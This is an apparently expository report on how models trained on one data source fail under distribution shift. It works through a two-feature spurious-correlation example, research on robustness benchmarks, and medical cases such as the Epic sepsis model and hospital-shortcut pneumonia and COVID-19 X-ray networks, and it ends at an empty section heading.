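Suppose a classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, from two features. Given y, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The core feature has mean y and the spurious feature has mean 2y. The core feature has the same relation to the label in every data source, but the spurious feature doesn't reliably predict the label outside the training data.

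The best linear rule for the training data returns the sign of

core feature + 2 × spurious feature.

When the label is +1, this score has a mean of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the error is Φ(−5/√5), or 1.3%, where Φ(z) is the standard normal probability below z. With plenty of training data, the training and held-out errors are both 1.3%. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to both features raises each feature's variance from 1 to 1.25 and the score's variance from 5 to 6.25. The error becomes Φ(−5/2.5), or 2.3%.

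Suppose that in a new source the spurious feature is no longer related to the label, so its mean is always 0. The mean of the score falls from 5 to 1 while its variance stays at 5, and the error is Φ(−1/√5), or 33%. If the relationship is reversed instead, the spurious feature has a mean of −2y, the mean of the score is 1 − 4 = −3, and the error is Φ(3/√5), or 91%.

A rule that uses only the core feature has an error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Noise raises this to Φ(−1/√1.25), or 18.6%, but neither of the other shifts affects it.

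| | Both features | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out error | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Error with noise, σ = 0.5 | 2.3% | 18.6% |
| Flip rate, σ = 0.5 | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Error if the spurious link disappears | 33% | 15.9% |
| Error if the spurious link reverses | 91% | 15.9% |

Both rules have a train-test gap of zero, but the two-feature rule has a much lower held-out error. Its error also rises less under noise, by 1.0 point compared with 2.7 points for the core rule, and fewer of its predictions change. Dividing the noisy error by the clean error reverses this ranking, because the two-feature rule's error grows by a factor of 1.8 and the core rule's by only 1.2. But the two-feature rule's ratio is higher only because it makes so few mistakes without noise, not because it relies on a spurious feature.

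A stronger noise test would not help. The two-feature rule has lower error than the core rule at every noise level, and its error reaches 33% only at σ = 4.9, nearly five times each feature's standard deviation within a class. At that level, the core rule's error is 42%. This noise can never raise the error above 50%, whereas a reversed link raises it to 91%.

The 33% error also depends on how the link disappears. If the spurious feature still clusters around +2 and −2, but regardless of the label, half the examples look as they did in training and half look reversed. The error is then the average of 1.3% and 91%, which is 46%.

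However, the two-feature rule is still more accurate than the core rule if the link reverses for less than about 16% of the examples in the new source. A developer can't determine from the training data how large that share will be.

### What the checks leave out of the bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues set out which facts about a new source matter in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let S be the source of the training data, T the new source, and H the class of classifiers under consideration. For every classifier in H,

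error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ.

Held-out error estimates the error on S. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors on S and T that any single classifier in H can reach. It is large if no classifier in H works well on both S and T.

Neither check measures d or λ. Comparing training and held-out error uses only examples from S. Noise injection measures the error on one T, the noisy version of S, and gives no information about the distance from S to any other source. A developer can estimate d from unlabelled examples from the new source but needs labelled ones to estimate λ.

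In the two-feature example with a reversed link, a linear rule that uses only the sign of the core feature and one that uses only the sign of the spurious feature disagree on 17% of examples from S and 83% of examples from T, so ½d is at least 65 points. The core rule has the lowest total error, 15.9% on each source, so λ is 32 points. The bound is therefore at least 1.3 + 65 + 32, or about 98%. The real error of 91% is within the bound, but a bound this high would not help anyone choose a model.

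The bound limits the gap between the two errors, so it can guarantee a precise prediction only when they are nearly equal. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that the bound doesn't explain why, in many experiments, accuracy on shifted data can be predicted from held-out accuracy even though it is much lower.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large image networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on data from a different source, then plotted one against the other. They plotted both as Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In many of the plots, the models lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on the different-source data that the line accounts for.

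| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
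| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For the satellite images and the two replacement photograph sets, the model with the higher held-out accuracy was almost always more accurate on the new data too. Changing a model's size, settings or training time changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same linear trend. The trend is much weaker for networks trained from scratch on the wildlife data, although Miller and colleagues list it among their linear trends.

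Even if the models' accuracies fall exactly on a line, a developer can predict only their order on the new data from held-out accuracy, because the line's position differs from one shift to another. For example, if Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on the new data is 0.7 times its held-out value, models with held-out accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% will be 72%, 88% and 95% accurate on the new data. To find the 0.7, the developer needs several models and labelled examples from the new source.

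*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to avoid needing labels by measuring how often two networks give the same answer on unlabelled examples. When agreement on one source is linearly related to agreement on the other, accuracy on the two sources tends to follow a similar line.

To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analysed a model much like the two-feature example but with far more features. Each class has a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The shift rescales the class means, changes the variance and moves the means in a random direction. For linear classifiers, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on the new data is then nearly proportional to Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on the old, and the deviations shrink as one over the square root of the number of features. With 100,000 features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction any one classifier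 uses to separate the classes. This does not hold in the two-feature example, where the shift changes exactly the feature that the rule relies on most.

The same analysis shows that a noise test can be redundant. In the two-feature example, noise with σ = 0.5 multiplies Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, for every linear rule whose boundary passes through the origin. The held-out error of such a rule is therefore enough to calculate its error under noise.

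For image networks, held-out accuracy predicted accuracy under independent pixel noise poorly, with an R² of 0.44, because photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, while the noise is equally strong in all of them. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. A developer can therefore learn something from a test with independent noise that held-out accuracy doesn't show, but it may apply only to noise.

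Networks trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10 also deviated from the line. Miller and colleagues limited these networks' answers to the CIFAR-10 classes and found that they lost less accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set than the line predicted. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting patterns specific to the original dataset, and the rest from the new images being harder.

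### Equal held-out error, unequal results elsewhere

Miller and colleagues found that held-out accuracy failed most clearly as a predictor on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training images, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with a held-out accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Large differences remained even after the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

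Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. The same training data and fitting procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, and something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets. They test for this by training the same model several times with different seeds and comparing the copies on stress tests, with inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe differences between the copies as a conservative indicator of whether a training procedure can produce a robust model.

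The problem also occurs with text. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues with BERT, an early language model. Copies trained with different seeds were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another on ordinary test data, but their results varied widely on HANS, a test set for which superficial cues such as shared words are misleading.

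A noise test does not necessarily separate such models. In the two-feature example, consider two rules that return the signs of

core + spurious and core + 7 × spurious.

Both rules have a held-out error of 1.7%, which rises to 2.9% under noise with σ = 0.5. Their errors and flip rates are equal at every noise level. But if the spurious feature loses its link to the label, the error is 24% for the rule that gives that feature equal weight and 44% for the rule that gives it seven times the weight. More held-out data from the original source would only confirm that the rules are equally good on that source.

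### When better held-out accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

The model with the lowest held-out error can also be the worst one on a new source. As the weight on the spurious feature in the two-feature example increases from 0 to 0.5 to 2, the held-out error falls from 15.9% to 3.7% to 1.3%. On a new source where the feature's link to the label is reversed, the error rises from 15.9% to 50% to 91% over the same weights.

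Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in real data because several large studies had reported never seeing it. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the original networks, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as held-out accuracy rose.

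The held-out accuracies fell in a narrow range, so the pattern was often hard to see. To widen the range, the researchers also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. The held-out accuracies of these classifiers varied much more. In many of the plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

Earlier studies missed the pattern, they argue, because of which classifiers were plotted together. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in a single plot, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital.

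They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph in the training data predicts the type of bird. A developer who stopped training at the highest held-out accuracy would have missed the version of the model that did best on the shifted data.

These findings are compatible with Miller and colleagues' results on other datasets. A modern network can be more accurate than an old one on both sources, even if training the modern network further raises its accuracy on one source and lowers it on the other. A line fitted to the accuracies of hundreds of very different models is therefore good evidence for choosing between models far apart in accuracy, but much weaker evidence for choosing between two versions that differ by half a point.

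### Memorizing wrong labels

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that memorizing wrong labels can cause the inverse pattern when the data also contain spurious or irrelevant features. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious clue to the label, then tested them on data without this artificial link.

With correct labels, networks that fitted the training data perfectly showed the usual positive relation between the two accuracies. With a label-noise rate of 50%, the relation became negative among networks that fitted all the training labels. It remained positive, though weaker, among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because the researchers stopped training early. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, the relation was also positive at low rates of label noise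 and negative at high rates.

If the held-out labels are as noisy as the training labels, a network that has memorized the training labels will have a wide train-test gap, because it can't predict the random mistakes in the held-out labels. Comparing the two errors would therefore give a warning, but it would not show that the network with the lower held-out error is the worse choice for the new source.

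Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier that gives small weights to many irrelevant features. Small changes in these features can add up to a large change in the score. For example, suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and an example has a score of 1, where any positive score means "yes". If a new source lowers every irrelevant feature by 0.2, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, to −1, and the answer changes to "no".

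Random noise has a much smaller effect. Independent noise with σ = 1 changes each feature by about five times as much, but the changes mostly cancel out. The resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32, so the answer changes only 0.08% of the time, and the prediction would look very stable in a noise test.

In synthetic experiments with linear classifiers, more training data always improved held-out accuracy, but it reduced accuracy on the shifted data when the labels were noisy. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier has to use more irrelevant features to fit them all.

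Sanyal and colleagues found that spurious features alone did not reverse the relation in their datasets, but it does reverse in the two-feature example, which has no wrong labels. This is probably because the core features reveal different amounts about the label. In their theory, the core features determine the label completely, so an accurate classifier needs nothing else. In the two-feature example, a classifier that uses only the core feature has an error of 15.9%, and it can reduce that error only by using the spurious feature.

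### Does robustness to corruption carry over to natural shifts?

Tests with noise, blur and other corruptions would be more useful if they predicted robustness to differences between real datasets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether they do, using 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The paper calls a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified.

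A plain comparison of accuracies on shifted data would mostly have shown which models were better in general. The researchers therefore defined effective robustness as

accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary test accuracy.

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to models built without special steps to make them robust. Suppose the line predicts 70% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 82% for a model with 90%. If the models actually reach 75% and 76%, their effective robustness is +5 and −6 points, even though the second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

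Effective robustness can also improve while a model's accuracy on shifted data falls, if its ordinary accuracy falls by even more. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes accuracy on shifted data. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, few methods improved effective robustness. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and the best of these gained 2.1 points. More data did not always help, since a network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

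The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the rebuilt test set was 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. No single corruption consistently predicted robustness across the natural shifts. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to differences between datasets.

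The rebuilt test set may make the correlation look weaker than it is. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on this set almost perfectly, so the remaining differences are only a point or two. Sampling error is nearly as large, at about ±0.9 points for 10,000 images. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts they tested.

One of these shifts resembles a natural noise test. The researchers took frames from videos and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any of the nearly identical neighbouring frames. On one of the two video sets, networks trained on adversarial perturbations scored an average of 6.7 points higher than expected from their ordinary accuracy, a difference called effective robustness. But training ResNet-50 networks this way lowered their accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

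### Paintings, blurry photographs and French shops

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) dispute the conclusion that robustness to synthetic changes does not help with natural ones. They built several new test sets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries. Another has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. A third has Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, and the task is to identify the type of business.

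The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with different kinds of altered images. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor. Style transfer makes photographs look like artworks, and DeepAugment distorts them with a damaged image-processing network. The table shows error rates.

| Training | ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
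|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%, almost 11 points below the ordinary network's, without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs. Effective robustness can therefore be large on a natural shift. Every method that helped with ImageNet-C also helped with the blurry photographs.

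None of this carried over to French shopfronts. All the networks had trained on shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, and their error roughly doubled on the French ones. AugMix had the lowest error, only 1.3 points below that of the ordinary network. Images from a different camera or an earlier year had little effect on any network's error, so the large increase in France seems to be due to how French buildings and shops look.

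Training with speckle noise is the training method closest to a noise test, and it did little to reduce error on any of these shifts. It reduced the error on ImageNet-R by 1.8 points and slightly increased it on the shopfronts from both regions. These results concern training with noise rather than scores in a noise test, but they make it unlikely that such networks do poorly on these shifts because they lack noise stability.

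Taori and colleagues accept much of the result for ImageNet-R. In their own analysis, combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives an effective robustness of 11.2 points on that dataset. Some models trained on extra data gained more, up to 29.1 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues question whether those gains count, because much of the extra data came from Instagram, where people post many paintings and drawings. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard training set, reduced its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

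How closely the synthetic changes resemble the real differences between sources explains most of the disagreement, as it does for transfer between corruptions. Paintings and blurry photographs differ from ordinary photographs in texture and fine detail, which synthetic changes also alter. French shops differ from North American shops in architecture and signs, and applying a filter to pictures of North American shops doesn't reproduce those differences.

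### Stability measured on the new data

The strongest evidence that stability predicts accuracy under shift comes from Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. They tested 150 ImageNet models on the ordinary test set and seven shifted ones, including sketches, renditions and blurred images. They measured stability by rotating each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removing its colour, rather than by adding noise.

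For each pair of original and transformed images, they calculated a score called effective invariance. It is 0 if the model gives the two images different labels. If the labels agree, it is

√(confidence on the original × confidence on the transformed image).

A model that labels both images "dog" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 scores √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.79. On every test set, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was above 0.88 for rotation and above 0.82 for colour removal. These correlations use a scale for accuracy that stretches values near 0% and 100%.

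This is much stronger than the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but Deng and colleagues measured invariance on the shifted images themselves. For example, they rotated sketches to predict accuracy on sketches. Their score needs no labels, but it does need examples from the new source, which a noise test on the original held-out data doesn't use. They also correlated the score with accuracy itself, while Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which leaves out everything that ordinary accuracy can predict.

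The choice of score also mattered. The drop in accuracy after transforming the images, the closest equivalent to a noise-error curve, tracked accuracy well on the ordinary test set but not on the shifted ones. Checking only whether the predicted label stayed the same, as a flip rate does, worked less well than effective invariance. Average confidence alone also correlated less strongly with accuracy, so the result does not only reflect more accurate models being more confident.

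A high score still doesn't prove that a classifier is accurate, since one that always gives the same answer with full confidence also scores 1. The correlation holds among networks built to classify ImageNet photographs, but Deng and colleagues warn that it may fail for networks designed to ignore rotation. They did not test a geographic shift such as the one from North American to French shops.

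### Tables of data

In tabular data, the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes from one source to another, which is called concept shift. This exposes a limit of the two checks that image experiments can hide, since a picture of a dog usually remains a picture of a dog wherever it comes from. WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark by Jiashuo Liu and colleagues, found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift in the tabular datasets it examined.

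Noise injection can't reproduce concept shift because the tester keeps every original outcome. Suppose a model predicts house prices perfectly and all prices then rise by 40%. Its predictions will be 29% too low, even if they barely change when someone adds noise to the floor areas.

TableShift, a benchmark from the same year by Josh Gardner and colleagues, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and health care. Here too, models with higher held-out accuracy tended to be more accurate after the shift. The size of the drop in accuracy was closely related to how much the outcome frequencies had changed, which is another property of the new source that neither check measures.

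### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on changes that gradually increase in strength, and again finds that held-out and shifted accuracy are correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy as the images changed. But after controlling for held-out accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358 in one family of vision transformers. The paper concludes that the larger models did better because of their higher held-out accuracy, not because they had more parameters.

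*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks that have the same architecture but were trained with different methods. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict how well methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as objects from classes absent from the training data, worked on these networks. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different ability from classifying shifted images correctly, so the result does not contradict the lines that Miller and colleagues found. It matters to developers who plan to have a model pass unfamiliar cases to a person, because the most accurate model may not be the best at recognizing them.

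Researchers agree that held-out accuracy ranks models well on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, and that it can be a very poor predictor of accuracy at a new hospital. They still disagree, mostly about which kind of shift is typical. Researchers who collect mild shifts find a linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new data, but those who look for spurious features find exceptions to it. A developer with data from only one source cannot know which kind of shift to expect.

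## What do failures in use show, and what should be tested besides?

Models that do well in development often do worse in use for reasons that neither comparing train and test error nor adding noise covers. The labels may not measure what users need to know, or the model may rely on clues found only where the training data came from. Many of the best-documented cases are medical, because hospitals can compare a model's predictions with what later happened to patients.

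### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing scores 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Raising alerts for a random 18% would have missed 82%. Sepsis occurred in 12% of hospitalizations with an alert, compared with 7% of all hospitalizations, so an alert was only weak evidence of sepsis.

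Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why the model did worse in their study than in Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Part of the drop therefore comes from testing the model on a harder task, and Singh does not consider Epic's analysis wrong. But a hospital buys such a model to find the patients its doctors have missed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

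Comparing training and held-out error could not have revealed this problem, because both sets had the same kind of labels. Adding noise to the inputs could not have revealed it either, because the labels stay the same.

The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

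### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They kept all of each patient's images in the same set and stopped training when performance on separate validation images stopped improving. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network.

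Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was almost enough to predict the diagnosis. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and breaks ties at random, has an AUC of

0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86.

This rule uses no information about patients' lungs. A network could easily learn it, because another network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of held-out images from these two hospitals. That network could identify the hospital from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but also from most other parts of the image.

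Knowing which hospital a patient attended does not help to rank patients within that hospital. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so the 0.815 in Indiana was not really a drop. The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading, which a separate AUC for each hospital could have shown without any outside data.

The researchers then built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to vary how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. All five datasets had the same overall rate of pneumonia.

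| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, held-out data from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks rank in exactly the opposite order on the Indiana X-rays as on held-out data. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure there has a margin of about 0.09, and the exact order may be luck. But the two-feature example predicts this pattern when a model gives more weight to a spurious feature.

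Zech and colleagues stress that this is not ordinary overfitting, since every result comes from held-out images. The train-test gap could have been zero throughout. Pixel noise would hide some of the clues to the hospital, but it would also hide signs of pneumonia, so a tester could not tell from a fall in AUC which the network had been using.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays without COVID-19 from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays without COVID-19.

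Their networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays had the same problem in the other direction, even though all the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler models did not transfer any better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

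To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from the reported p-values, none of these swaps lowered the odds as much in the positive image, and only four raised them as much in the negative one.

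A model's performance on the same task can also change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a trained network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when researchers retested it on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. They considered the date of the X-rays, vaccination, age, sex and disease severity as possible reasons, so the passage of time may not be the whole explanation.

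### A second version that held up

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, based on decision trees, and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recorded the new model's predictions in real time during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old model, which ran silently in the background, did worse at every site, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

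All four health systems had fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it works without fine-tuning. The AUC also doesn't reflect how much the alert threshold needed to catch the same share of cases differs between health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected or get far more alerts. Even with the right local threshold, 74% to 87% of the patients with an alert did not have sepsis.

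The model also needs a blood count to produce reliable scores in a patient's first hour. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The table shows whether either check would have revealed these problems. None of these studies reports running noise injection, so the answers for that test are judgements based on how it works.

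| Failure | Does the train-test gap show it? | Does noise injection show it? | Test that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sepsis model: labels reflect billing and clinicians' actions | No | No | Local test with the hospital's own definition, using only scores from before treatment |
| Pneumonia network: the hospital predicts the diagnosis | No | Not reliably | Separate AUC for each hospital, then a test at a new one |
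| COVID-19 networks: markers and positioning predict the diagnosis | No | Not reliably | Test at other hospitals, and exchange of markers |
| COVID-19 network: worse on recent images | No | Probably not | Test on later data, and monitoring with new labels |
| Second sepsis model: the right threshold differs between hospitals | No | No | Error rates at the chosen threshold, at each hospital |

### Splitting by site and by date

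A developer with data from five hospitals can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site. The developer must choose the model's settings without the test hospital's data and should report all five results, not just their average.

The number of positive cases usually limits how precise such a test is. The Indiana data included 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

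An external result also depends on how hard the new examples are. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a network whose AUC was 5% to 11% higher on external X-rays than on X-rays from the source of its training data. The external set had more images on which human readers agreed, and these were easier to classify. Testing a simple model or human readers on the same images helps separate a change in difficulty from a change in the model's reliability.

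Good performance on external data does not rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from both of their datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could use sex to predict the disease and still pass the external test.

To test by date, the developer trains the model on all data from before a cut-off and tests it on data from after. Testing on each later quarter separately shows how the error changes over time. If it rises from 5% in the first quarter after the cut-off to 6% in the second and 9% in the third, for example, the developer can estimate how soon the model will need retraining.

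### Which groups to compare

Error by subgroup usually means error by age, sex or ethnicity. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared AUCs across such groups and found that performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group. But two groups can have the same AUC while a shared alert threshold misses far more cases in one of them, because that group's scores are all lower. Fazilati and colleagues therefore recommend comparing false positive and false negative rates between groups.

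The groups should also reflect how the data was produced. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 held-out X-rays. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use differences between the scanners to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

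### Noise from measured errors

Noise injection is more informative if the standard deviation of the added noise, σ, comes from real measurements. One way to estimate σ is to measure the same thing twice. If the two readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. For example, if repeated blood pressure readings differ with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, σ is about 5 mmHg.

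The held-out data already contain this error, so adding another 5 mmHg would simulate a worse instrument than the one in use. To simulate a cheaper monitor with an error of 8 mmHg, the tester should add noise with a standard deviation of

√(8² − 5²) ≈ 6.2 mmHg.

This still misses a monitor that always reads 10 mmHg too high, which the tester can simulate by adding 10 to every reading.

Data-entry mistakes rarely look like Gaussian noise. Suppose an audit finds that a new hospital records 2% of weights in pounds instead of kilograms. In those records, an 80 kg patient appears to weigh about 176 kg, while the other 98% of records are correct. Gaussian noise with the same mean squared error would have a standard deviation of about 14 kg and would change every record. A realistic test would multiply a random 2% of the weights by 2.2.

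Missing inputs need a similar test. Balendran and colleagues list studies that removed values at random or in non-random patterns, or removed a feature entirely. For the second sepsis model, a realistic test would delete early blood counts, because hospitals differ in how quickly they can produce them.

### Stress tests and a written specification

The exchange of markers is a good template for other stress tests. The tester picks something that should not affect the answer, changes only that, and compares the effect with that of equally large random changes. A model that always gives the same answer would pass such tests, so a second set should change something that does matter, for example by removing the signs of disease from an image, and check that the prediction changes.

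No one can run every possible stress test, so testers have to choose. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose that developers write down the choice in advance, in a specification for each task. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks, and no test can cover every use. Each specification lists the changes likely in practice and the aspects of performance to protect from them.

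Their example list for a chatbot that helps patients request non-prescription medicine includes typing errors, missing patient information, drug interactions, drugs that do not exist and conversations of up to 12 turns. For a model that drafts reports on MRI scans, the list includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common imaging faults and images that do not show human anatomy. In some of these cases, the model should refuse the task, but a test of accuracy alone would count the refusal as a failure.

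Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness test. The most common evidence of robustness, given for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several datasets, which the researchers consider weak because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Only 9.8% of the models had been tested on data from external sites.

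Their two example lists still lack a tolerance, the largest acceptable loss of performance. A complete entry for the pneumonia network might read: "Replace the marker in each held-out X-ray with one from another hospital. The AUC must not fall by more than 0.01."

### When someone wants the model to fail

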